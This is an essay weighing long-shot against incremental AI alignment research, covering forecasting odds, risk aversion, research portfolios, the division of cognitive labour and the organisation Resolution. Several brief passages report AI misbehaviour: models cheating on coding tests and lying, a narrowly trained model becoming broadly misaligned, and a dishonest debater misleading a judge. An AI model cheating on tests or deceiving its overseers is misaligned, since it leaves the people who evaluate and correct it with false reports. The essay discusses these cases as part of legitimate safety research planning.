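An outside forecast for related work comes from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, where *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* has stood at 26%. But very few people had traded on it, and the bar for success was lower, since a public statement by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment could be enough to resolve it as yes.

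Some researchers have rejected the idea of estimating their odds. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader asked about the chances of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical foundations of safe AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people sometimes do what seems impossible, that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of this, and that they could work out the probability after succeeding. Carl Shulman, a research fellow there, thought a "medium" chance of MIRI making the decisive difference was a big overestimate. He still considered its work worthwhile, because even a much smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify it.

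Yudkowsky's attitude may help someone concentrate on a hard problem, but it doesn't help them choose which problem to work on. Success wouldn't reveal the odds either, because once a project has worked, one that had a one in a thousand chance looks the same as one that had a one in ten chance.

Some evidence also suggests that alignment results can surprise the field. Researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many other ways. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that people in a small survey had not expected this result, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes those surveyed as experts. But this is a single result, and it became well known partly because it was surprising.

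Nobody appears to have collected alignment researchers' odds for their own projects and scored them against the results, as Benjamin and colleagues did for trials. The studies of trials and papers also concern events that happen fairly often. They give good reason to suspect that a researcher's 1% estimate is too high, but they can't be used to determine whether the true figure is 0.3% or 0.9%.

### When overconfidence helps the group

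Correcting every researcher's estimate of their odds could make the field learn less. Bernardo and Welch (2001) argue in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* that groups learn little when most people copy others, and that overconfident people help by acting on what they privately know.

Suppose one of two research directions, A and B, is better, and each researcher has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. They choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. If the first two follow their hunches and pick A, a calibrated third researcher should pick A even if her own hunch favours B, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so the group learns nothing from any hunch after the first two. The first two hunches will both be wrong 9% of the time, and the whole field will then go the wrong way.

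A researcher who believes her hunches are right 90% of the time would pick B. She would be wrong 70% of the time in this situation, but her choice would reveal her hunch to everyone else and give the field a chance to change course. In Bernardo and Welch's model, a group therefore does better with some overconfident members. The best proportion depends on the size of the group, how overconfident those members are and how accurate private information is.

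Overconfidence might also improve a project's odds. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) lists ambition, resolve and persistence among the suggested benefits of overconfidence. If it made a researcher work hard enough to raise her chance of success from 0.3% to 0.5%, the long shot would become the better choice. But Cooper and colleagues worried that extreme optimism might lead founders to prepare badly or miss problems.

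Bernardo and Welch argue that the group benefits because someone tries B and others learn from it. A calibrated researcher who knew the odds were poor could also try B if a funder paid her to. Overconfidence is most useful where nobody will pay for exploration, and it helps much less if failed projects go unreported.

### Getting better odds

A researcher can start with the success rate of a reference class and adjust for what is different about her project. Past alignment agendas are an obvious choice, but their record is short and people dispute which ones succeeded. It would take about 660 failures in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of 0.45%, the break-even point in the worked example. A much shorter record could still show that a claim of 30% is implausible. Since researchers seem to rank projects better than they estimate odds, it makes sense to use their judgement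 to rank projects and the reference class to set the general level of the odds.

Forecasts from people who have not chosen the project avoid the selection effect, although outsiders may know too little to forecast well. AI systems may help with some choices. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on past results, and it was right on 29 of 45 pairs of ideas, compared with 22 for the experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses the same approach with 11,488 pairs. Both rely on benchmark results, so they offer little help with a theory that has no benchmark yet.

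If a researcher writes down her odds beforehand, with a definition of success and a deadline, she can't adjust them in hindsight. She will learn most from forecasts about individual steps, because she gets those results before the final one and can use them to revise the odds of the whole project. Suppose she gives each of 30 steps, across several projects, a 60% chance of working, and only ten work. A five-step plan that would have about an 8% chance of success at 60% per step has about a 0.4% chance at her actual success rate.

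## Being risk-neutral about impact and risk-averse about one's own life

A researcher who knew the exact odds of a long shot would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If the project fails, she may lose income and reputation, and the world may be no safer. Many writers on doing good advise people like her to be cautious about their own lives but much less so about their impact.

### What a gamble is worth

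A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth to someone. Extra money usually adds less utility as a person gets richer. Another $10,000 a year can mean a safer home for someone who earns $30,000, while someone who earns $5 million would barely notice it. Status probably works similarly. A researcher needs enough of a reputation for people to read her papers and hire her, but further fame does less for her.

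The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person would value exactly as highly. Suppose a researcher can have a sure salary of $100,000 a year, or a gamble with a 1% chance of $5 million a year and a 99% chance of $60,000. The gamble's mean is

0.01 × $5,000,000 + 0.99 × $60,000 = $109,400.

Now suppose her utility is the logarithm of her income, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. The certainty equivalent *C* then satisfies

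log *C* = 0.01 × log 5,000,000 + 0.99 × log 60,000,

which gives about $62,700. She should take the sure salary, even though the gamble pays more on average. The chance of $5 million would have to be about 11.5% for the two options to be equally good.

The same numbers could stand for people protected from harm. A safe project protects 100,000 people, while a long shot has a 1% chance of protecting 5 million and otherwise protects 60,000. If everyone's safety matters equally, protecting the five-millionth person matters as much as protecting the first. Someone who cares only about the total number of people protected may choose the long shot, which protects 109,400 on average, and still turn down the same gamble with their salary.

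### The case for taking more risk with impact

Carl Shulman made this argument about careers in *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. He used data on American startups funded by venture capital from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward. The founders' shares were worth $9.2 million per team on average, but about two-thirds of teams ended up with less than $1 million.

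The table gives Hall and Woodward's certainty equivalents for those shares and the same calculation for the salary gamble. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses value to a person. It is 0 if extra money never loses value to them and 1 for logarithmic utility.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Salary gamble | Founding team's shares |
|---|---|---|
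| 0 | $109,400 | $9.2 million |
| 1 | $62,700 | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $60,600 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | $60,300 | $0.6 million |

Shulman's example is Sam, a Google engineer who gives to charity. A tenth pair of shoes does little for Sam, but a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. A one in ten chance of donating $10,000 is therefore about as good as a sure donation of $1,000. If Sam promises charity half of any startup proceeds above $10 million, he can take a large risk with his donations while adding little risk to his own standard of living.

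Tomasik (2013) argued similarly that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as happy. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* applied the argument to alignment, comparing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a malaria charity that could save a life fairly reliably for around $3,000.

Unlike Sam, an alignment researcher can't expect success to compensate her for risking her income. If Sam's startup succeeds, it makes him rich and also pays for vaccines, whereas an alignment breakthrough mostly benefits other people.

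### Where the case weakens

Doing good can also have diminishing returns. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, because he would struggle to find enough excellent charities. On that guess, he should give up a sure $1 million for a chance at $1 billion only if the chance is at least 1 in 500, and perhaps 1 in 300. Without diminishing returns, 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Returns in research can diminish faster, because a second solution may add very little once one team has fully solved a problem.

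80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* also accepts that returns diminish. It says that giving up a sure $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million is reasonable, but doubts that a 20% chance of $10 billion is better than a sure $2 billion. The second gamble is a weak test of how quickly returns diminish, because its expected value is also $2 billion and any diminishing returns would make it a bad deal.

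Because of diminishing returns, research bets are worth less when they would succeed or fail together. Suppose ten researchers each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and only the first solution matters. If their chances are independent, the tenth adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance that someone succeeds. If all ten projects would succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the tenth adds nothing. Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) makes the related point that money is worth more to a cause in some possible worlds than in others. Money for reducing catastrophic risk, for example, is most valuable in troubled times. By the same reasoning, a research bet is worth more if it would pay off in the worlds where other safety methods fail.

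A risk-neutral researcher gives a 1% chance of harm the same weight as a 1% chance of an equally large benefit. 80,000 Hours instead advises people to first change or drop any option that might do serious harm, and then pursue the largest benefits. Taken literally, this advice could rule out a lot of ambitious safety research, because almost any influential method might do harm if people trust it too much. The advice is easier to follow if "might" means a substantial chance of harm that the researcher cannot reduce.

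Risk neutrality causes a different problem when the chance of success is very small. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet everything they have, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so a risk-neutral person should keep betting. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but there is only a 0.12% chance that anything is left. According to *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, explicitly endorsed such bets.

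Most alignment projects don't depend on such extreme odds. Christiano's estimate that the Alignment Research Center's work could lower takeover risk from 20% to 19.6% amounts to a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover. But better odds don't help if the expected value of the far future is undefined. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that it is, because our evidence supports a distribution of possible values with extremely heavy tails. He proposes an extension of expected value theory to handle such cases, and says they also provide an argument for moral risk aversion.

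### Risk aversion about the world

Some philosophers deny that a rational person must rank gambles by expected value, even when the values already measure how good the outcomes are. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble's possible values, from worst to best, are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, then

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

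where *P*ᵢ is the chance of getting at least *u*ᵢ. The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A risk-avoidant person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. In Buchak's example, a gamble yields 2, 3 or 6 with chances of 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected value is 4, but this person values it at 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

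With the same *r*, the safe project from the worked example is worth 0.81 and the long shot only 0.02. But these values include only what the researcher adds, not the danger the world already faces. Buchak compares three kinds of programme that improve a world that might go very badly or very well. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, a 10% chance of a triumph worth 100, and otherwise an ordinary outcome worth 0.

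| Programme | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance: makes disaster 1 percentage point less likely | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady increase: adds 1.25 to the ordinary outcome | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket: makes triumph 1 percentage point more likely | 1 | 0.21 |

Work to prevent an AI catastrophe is a form of insurance. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out therefore has more reason to do it than someone who is risk-neutral, even if the work will probably make no difference.

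This attitude also gives no reason to prefer incremental work when both projects aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each unit in the worked example reduces it by 0.05 percentage points, so that a successful long shot eliminates it. Allowing for the chance of failure, the safe project lowers the risk to 9.955% and the long shot lowers it to 9.9%. Even a very risk-averse person should prefer 9.9% if all that matters is whether the catastrophe happens.

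Aversion to ambiguity, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, can favour steadier work. Suppose the insurance might reduce the chance of disaster by anywhere from 0 to 2 percentage points, so its gain in expected value is between 0 and 2. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 and the best case a weight of 0.25 values it at 0.5, half as much as the steady programme. But an incremental alignment project may be almost certain to produce a paper and still have a very uncertain effect on the risk of catastrophe.

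The insurance result also assumes that the work makes the worst outcomes less likely. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew points out that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely. He shows that a risk-averse rule can then favour hastening extinction, and he argues that morality requires such a rule. Snowden (2015), in a paper on whether altruists should give to more than one charity, argues instead that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic.

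Another objection is that people make many choices, and good and bad luck tend to average out. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's theory then gives approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that this argument fails to rule out risk aversion. In any case, one research career is too short for long shots to average out. If someone tried ten projects, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that none succeeded.

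### Wanting to make a difference oneself

People who choose safer ways of doing good often say that they are risk-averse. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this explanation works only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. Such people especially dislike the prospect of their work achieving nothing.

Their coin-toss example also works with two research projects. Suppose another team has a 50% chance of success, and the numbers below measure how well the world does.

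| | Other team succeeds | Other team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Researcher chooses project A | 20 | 10 |
| Researcher chooses project B | 10 | 25 |

Project A leads to a world worth either 10 or 20, and project B to one worth either 10 or 25, with a 50% chance of each outcome. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given value, and only B can reach 25. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about the world should choose it.

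But A is certain to add 10, while B adds either nothing or 25. If the researcher's utility is the square root of what she adds, A is worth √10 ≈ 3.16 to her and B is worth 0.5 × √25 = 2.5. She will choose A, which is worse for the world.

Greaves and colleagues also show how two such people can do worse as a pair when each avoids risk. Each can either save two lives for sure while causing a small harm, or take a risky option that saves four lives or none. The risky options are linked so that exactly one will work, as when two researchers test rival explanations and one must be right. Each person prefers the safe option if the harm is small enough, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had taken the risky option, they would have saved four lives without causing any harm.

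They conclude that these preferences are not purely benevolent, and suggest that people may really want their own lives to be meaningful. They don't claim that this is always wrong. Bradley Monton, whom they cite, argues that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny, because the sacrifice will almost certainly be for nothing.

One reply is that a researcher knows more about what her project might add than about how well the whole world will do, so she may reasonably use her own contribution as a guide. This reply is weaker when she knows how her project relates to other people's, as in the table. Another reply is that actually bringing about something good has moral value beyond having made it more likely. Even if that is true, the people she might protect have little reason to care who protects them.

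People could also be averse to risk in the difference they make as a group, and Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of collective failure then can't occur within the group. A researcher who fears wasting her career could therefore ask whether her field is likely to achieve something, instead of whether she is. *Better difference-making views* revises the idea in other ways to avoid the objections, and finds that most of the revised views could support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

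### Meeting personal needs first

A researcher can be cautious about her own life and risk-neutral about impact by choosing a project in two steps. First she works out what she and her family need, and rules out any project that would put those needs at serious risk. Then she compares the remaining projects by their expected impact, including any harm they might do.

Suppose a researcher's household spends $75,000 a year and a three-year long shot pays $60,000 a year. She needs $45,000 in savings to cover the gap, and another $37,500 if she wants six months to look for a job afterwards. With $82,500 saved, she can choose the project based on its impact. If a new child raises spending to $90,000 a year, she needs $135,000. Two researchers who agree about a project's value can therefore reasonably make different choices. A partner would share the consequences of failure, so she and her partner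 should agree on what the household needs before she commits.

Tomasik suggests emergency savings of a few hundred thousand dollars, which many junior researchers don't have. A backup plan can replace some of those savings. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Bill Gates, who made sure he could return to Harvard if Microsoft failed. A researcher might arrange a leave of absence or keep her engineering skills current. Some funders and employers can also take on part of the risk.

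Morale affects impact as well as happiness. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that aiming high demotivates some people, who would rather be confident of doing some good. If years without results wore a researcher down so much that her chance of success fell from 1% to 0.4%, the long shot's expected value would fall from 2.0 to 0.8, below the safe project's 0.9. She might avoid this by spending one day a week on incremental work. If that reduced the long shot's chance of success by a fifth, its expected value would still be 1.6, and she would have some useful results along the way.

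## Why a field may need both kinds of work

A researcher who tries ten long shots in her career will probably see all of them fail. A field can try a hundred at once, and it may have a good chance that at least one succeeds. That chance depends on what the projects have in common.

### A hundred long shots

If projects succeed or fail independently, and project *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of success, multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the chance that they all fail. Therefore

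P(at least one success) = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

For 100 projects like the long shot in the worked example, each with a 1% chance, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Each long shot has an expected value of 2.0, so 100 of them are worth 200 if their gains add up. If successes after the first add nothing, the set is worth 0.634 × 200, or about 127. That is still more than the 90 units that 100 safe projects would produce if their gains added up.

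The long shots lose this lead if they all rest on one assumption, for example that what researchers learn about today's models will hold for much more capable ones. Suppose the assumption is 20% likely to be true, and each project has a 5% chance of success if it is true and no chance otherwise. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 20%, and the set is worth only 40. Nobody could detect the problem by looking at one project, because its odds are the same whether or not the others share its assumption.

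Spreading the projects over several assumptions helps. In the table, each assumption is 20% likely and independent of the others.

| Grouping of the 100 projects | Chance of at least one success | Expected value if only the first success counts |
|---|---|---|
| All on one assumption | 20% | 40 |
| 50 on each of two | 34% | 67 |
| 20 on each of five | 50% | 99 |
| One on each of 100 | 63% | 127 |

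Going from one assumption to five adds 59 units, and going from five to 100 adds only another 28. A field can therefore get much of the benefit from a handful of approaches, as long as they rest on different assumptions.

The same arithmetic gives the best mix of long shots and safe projects. The *n*th independent long shot matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The 80th adds slightly more than a safe project's 0.9, and the 81st adds slightly less. A field of 100 people should therefore have 80 working on long shots and 20 on safe projects. If the long shots all share one assumption, the *n*th adds 2 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, and the best mix is 16 long shots and 84 safe projects, worth 98 in total. Two people could therefore agree about the odds and payoff of every project but disagree about whether the field should be mostly ambitious, because they disagree about whether the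 long shots share an assumption.

### What each kind of work does for the other

These sums treat the two kinds of work as separate, but each can change what the other is worth.

Small experiments can show where an existing method stops working and the field needs a new idea more than further fixes. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 80,000 Hours an example from his time at OpenAI. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Beth Barnes tested it with people, who debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team fixed one flaw in the procedure after another until they found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and the judge had no good reason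 to reject it. Irving said that this problem is easy to model mathematically but that nobody has a good solution.

New ideas in turn depend on ordinary engineering. Irving recalled that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, two colleagues had tried and failed to train language models on human feedback. The technique later became the main way of aligning commercial models.

Many ideas never get that far. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, and its founders write that no existing theory nonprofit has affected deep learning at the scale of the most capable models. If a successful idea has only a 50% chance of reaching practice, the long shot's expected value falls from 2.0 to 1.0, barely above the safe project's. With 80 independent long shots, engineers who raised that chance from 50% to 60% would add 11 units, as much as 12 safe projects.

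A good test can be worth even more. Suppose someone could find out whether the shared assumption is true before the 100 researchers choose their projects. If it is false, they can all do safe work, worth 90 units. If it is true, each long shot has a 5% chance of success, and the best mix is 47 long shots and 53 safe projects, worth about 230. The expected value with the test is 118, compared with 98 for the best mix without it, so the test is worth 20 units even though it makes no AI system safer on its own.

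### What one more researcher should do

A researcher who knows the ideal mix still has to find out what other people are doing. She should choose a long shot over a safe project if 50 independent long shots are under way, because another would add 1.21 units, but not if there are already 100, because another would then add only 0.73.

Shared assumptions matter more than the number of projects. If the 50 existing projects all depend on one assumption, a 51st that also depends on it adds only 0.15. A project with the same 1% odds that doesn't need the assumption adds 1.63, more than ten times as much. This may be the best argument for funding people with unfashionable ideas, but it holds only if their odds are not much lower than everyone else's.

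Irving applied marginal reasoning to the choice of employer. He said that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because so many already work at the companies that each adds less there. It would probably be bad if they all left, but each researcher decides only for themselves. He thought researchers tend to see themselves as the only person pursuing an agenda and forget that colleagues would partly replace them if they left.

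This reasoning can go wrong if many people use it at once. Suppose 70 people are working on independent long shots and 30 newcomers each calculate that one more long shot is worth 0.99. All 30 may choose long shots, although only ten should. They would do better to choose in turn, or at least to tell each other their plans.

### Whether scientists divide the work well by themselves

Philosophers have studied whether a scientific community can reach a good mix of approaches without anyone directing it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. Each chemist rationally chooses crystallography, so nobody tries model building, the only method that would have worked.

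Kitcher supposes that *n* people give a method a chance *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) of success. Here *p* is its chance with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods can't both work. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and the methods' chances with unlimited effort are 60% and 30%.

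| What the chemists do | Crystallography | Model building | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Divide in the best way | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

Kitcher's most surprising result, in the last row, is that selfish chemists do almost as well as a perfectly coordinated group. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize, a chemist does better where there are fewer rivals. With all 100 on crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of winning, while the first to leave would have a 1.5% chance. Chemists keep leaving until nobody would gain by switching.

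The result depends on effort paying off early. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people:

*p*(*n*) = *p*(3*n*² − 2*n*³/*kN*) / (*k*²*N*²),

up to *n* = *kN*, after which more people add nothing. If *k* is 0.3, each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and a good division gives a 90% chance of success. But if all 100 chemists start on crystallography, the first to leave would have only a 0.1% chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory directors who can move whole groups. In this example a laboratory of eight would be enough, because its members would each have a 0.66% chance and other chemists would then gain by joining them.

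Kitcher also gives historical cases. He thinks it was good for geology that Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. He says the same of a scientist who turned out to be wrong, Joseph Priestley, who went on defending the phlogiston theory of combustion after nearly every other chemist had given it up.

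In the chemists' problem, Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, and the prize goes only to people whose method worked. Alignment researchers, by contrast, may not be able to tell whether a method works on superintelligent systems until someone builds such a system. If they earn credit for results that merely look promising, competition may not lead anyone to work on the neglected methods the field needs.

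*Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, later challenged the assumptions behind Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. Weakening those assumptions, for example by letting scientists see only some of their colleagues' choices, could reverse the results.

Weisberg's web page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative, the "epistemic landscape". Each point is a research approach, and its height is the approach's payoff. Scientists have to explore the landscape without knowing its shape. In simulations that Weisberg and Muldoon published in 2009, "followers" preferred approaches that others had tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. The mavericks were much better at finding the peaks, which suggested that a field should have as many mavericks as possible.

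Two replies in 2015 challenged that conclusion. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors in the original study and argued that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma attributed the original result to implausible modelling choices. In her model, a community benefits from having both explorers and people who develop what the explorers find, if these researchers are flexible enough and know enough about each other's work. Of these models, hers comes closest to showing that a field needs both kinds of research, but it is a simulation, and nobody has measured the shape of alignment's landscape.

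### Resolution's planned portfolio

This division of labour is "neither planned nor explicit" in most of science, according to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010). Resolution, launched in June 2026 as Sequent, is an attempt to plan it. Its co-founder Irving had been chief scientist at UK AISI, and the other founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and have since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

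The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so they plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". They hope that any success would give people more confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano likewise gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

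Irving told 80,000 Hours that the six initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones), complexity theory, personas (the characters that models take on), agent foundations and philosophy. A handful of research directors will report to him but have substantial autonomy over their areas' research, culture and hiring. The founders want to keep the focus and strong opinions of small teams while sharing the costs of security and of automating research.

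They also expect the areas to fill gaps in each other's results. Learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for, and scalable oversight might supply that target. Debate might have a safe outcome in theory that training never reaches in practice, and learning theory might show whether training can reach it. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is two or three years away, they will have four to six chances to find such combinations.

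Gap-filling could matter a great deal. Suppose each of the six areas independently has a 1% chance of full success and a 10% chance of partial success. The chance of at least one full success is 5.9%. If any two partial successes could be combined into a full one, the overall chance of success would rise to 16.8%. If only a tenth of the cases with several partial successes led to a working combination, it would be about 7%. The founders give plausible examples of combinations, but they don't yet have a record of how often these work.

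### Doubts about the portfolio

Resolution may add fewer new bets than its list of research areas suggests. Timaeus was already working on learning theory, for instance, so only the extra progress from the merger counts as a gain. The founders acknowledge that they will compete with other new organisations for scarce experienced researchers. They also don't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and worry that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers and deprive the field of new ideas.

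Six areas may also be too many for the staff. If each area needs 30 people to reach its full potential, Kitcher's second formula gives a total of about 1.6 areas' worth of progress for six groups of ten, and 2 for two groups of 30. His first formula, with *k* at 0.05, gives about 2.4 for the six small groups and 1.6 for the two large ones. Irving thinks that a few people can be enough for an area, and that spending on computing usually has strongly diminishing returns, so even a very promising area shouldn't get everything. He also expects people to disagree until the very end about how much time is left, which makes it hard to know when to concentrate on one bet.

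All the areas depend partly on automating research. The founders expect most of their impact to come from this, but they are not confident that it will work in time. AI systems make mistakes, which are hardest to catch where the work relies on a researcher's judgement. The founders hope to catch more of them by checking ideas against both theory and experiments. Suppose 10% of an AI system's ideas are good, and each kind of check passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Then 33% of the ideas that pass one check are good, and 69% of those that pass both are good if the two checks' errors are independent.

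Another shared assumption is that alignment leaves some room for error. Irving said that if people have to specify a superintelligence's goals very precisely, "we're not going to make it". He hopes a model that starts close enough to good behaviour will help correct its own training.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In a debate with Irving in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, he said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). If Yudkowsky is right, every bet in the portfolio will fail. Someone who thinks he is 80% likely to be right should therefore give the portfolio at most a 20% chance of solving the problem, however many bets it contains. The portfolio could still be worth funding, partly because Resolution would treat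 clear evidence that alignment is this hard as a result in itself.

Irving's main reason for hope is that the field is at most about 25 years old and has spent most of that time on only a couple of approaches, so there may be easy discoveries left. That is a good reason to try new directions, but he also thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years, which would leave little time to find out which of them work.

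## Whether incremental safety results add up to a solution

The safe project in the worked example is worth 0.9 only if its result still helps when dangerous systems arrive. If the chance that it will still help is 30%, the project's expected value falls to 0.27. A field full of such projects could publish steadily while making little progress on safety.

Many researchers expect small empirical advances to accumulate until AI is adequately aligned. For this to happen, methods developed on today's models must carry over to stronger ones, failures must show up while people can still fix them, and later work must be able to fill the remaining gaps.

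A simple model shows how much depends on carrying over. Suppose researchers add *a* units of useful results with each generation of models, and a share *r* of all earlier results stays useful in the next generation. After *t* generations, the stock of useful results is

*a*(1 − *r*ᵗ) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose each generation adds 10 units of results and adequate alignment takes 50. If every result lasts, the field gets there in five generations. If 90% of earlier results survive each new generation, it takes seven. If only half survive, the total never exceeds 20. The field can reach 50 only if more than 80% survive.

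Nobody has measured *r* for alignment. Training on human feedback has lasted through many generations of models, but it depends on people being able to judge what a model does, and that could suddenly stop being true.

### Why small advances might be enough

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that in many mature fields, most of the work makes small components slightly better. He was replying to *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, a 2025 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. His main example was AI capabilities research, where improvements to data, network designs, training algorithms and hardware are mostly independent and their benefits multiply. If five teams each improve one component by 20%, the whole system becomes about 2.5 times as good (1.2⁵). He thought that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess work similarly.

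If AI improves gradually, developers can test their safety methods on each new system and correct flawed assumptions as they go, so the methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. But progress that is smooth relative to these inputs can still be fast in calendar time. If AI systems greatly speed up research, people could have only weeks to correct a mistake.

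Recent models have encouraged some researchers. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, saw worrying signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. But in January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

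*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but finds the improvement too slow for the rising stakes. If the rate of misbehaviour falls to a tenth of its former level while AI systems take on 100 times as many high-stakes tasks, the number of harmful actions rises tenfold.

Incremental work may not have to solve the whole problem if it can make AI systems trustworthy enough to do the remaining research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than experiments, because people can check it only by thinking about it. But he argues that automated experimenters could do a huge amount of work on better ways to check conceptual work, such as methods of overseeing AI and detecting deception.

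There is some evidence that AI systems can already do part of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. However, all ten failures had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether their methods worked.

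### Wentworth's criticism of easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 postmortem, Wentworth argued that the field rewards people for choosing tractable problems whether or not those problems matter. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has even when people can't check it. She realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

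This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After two years, two people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones.

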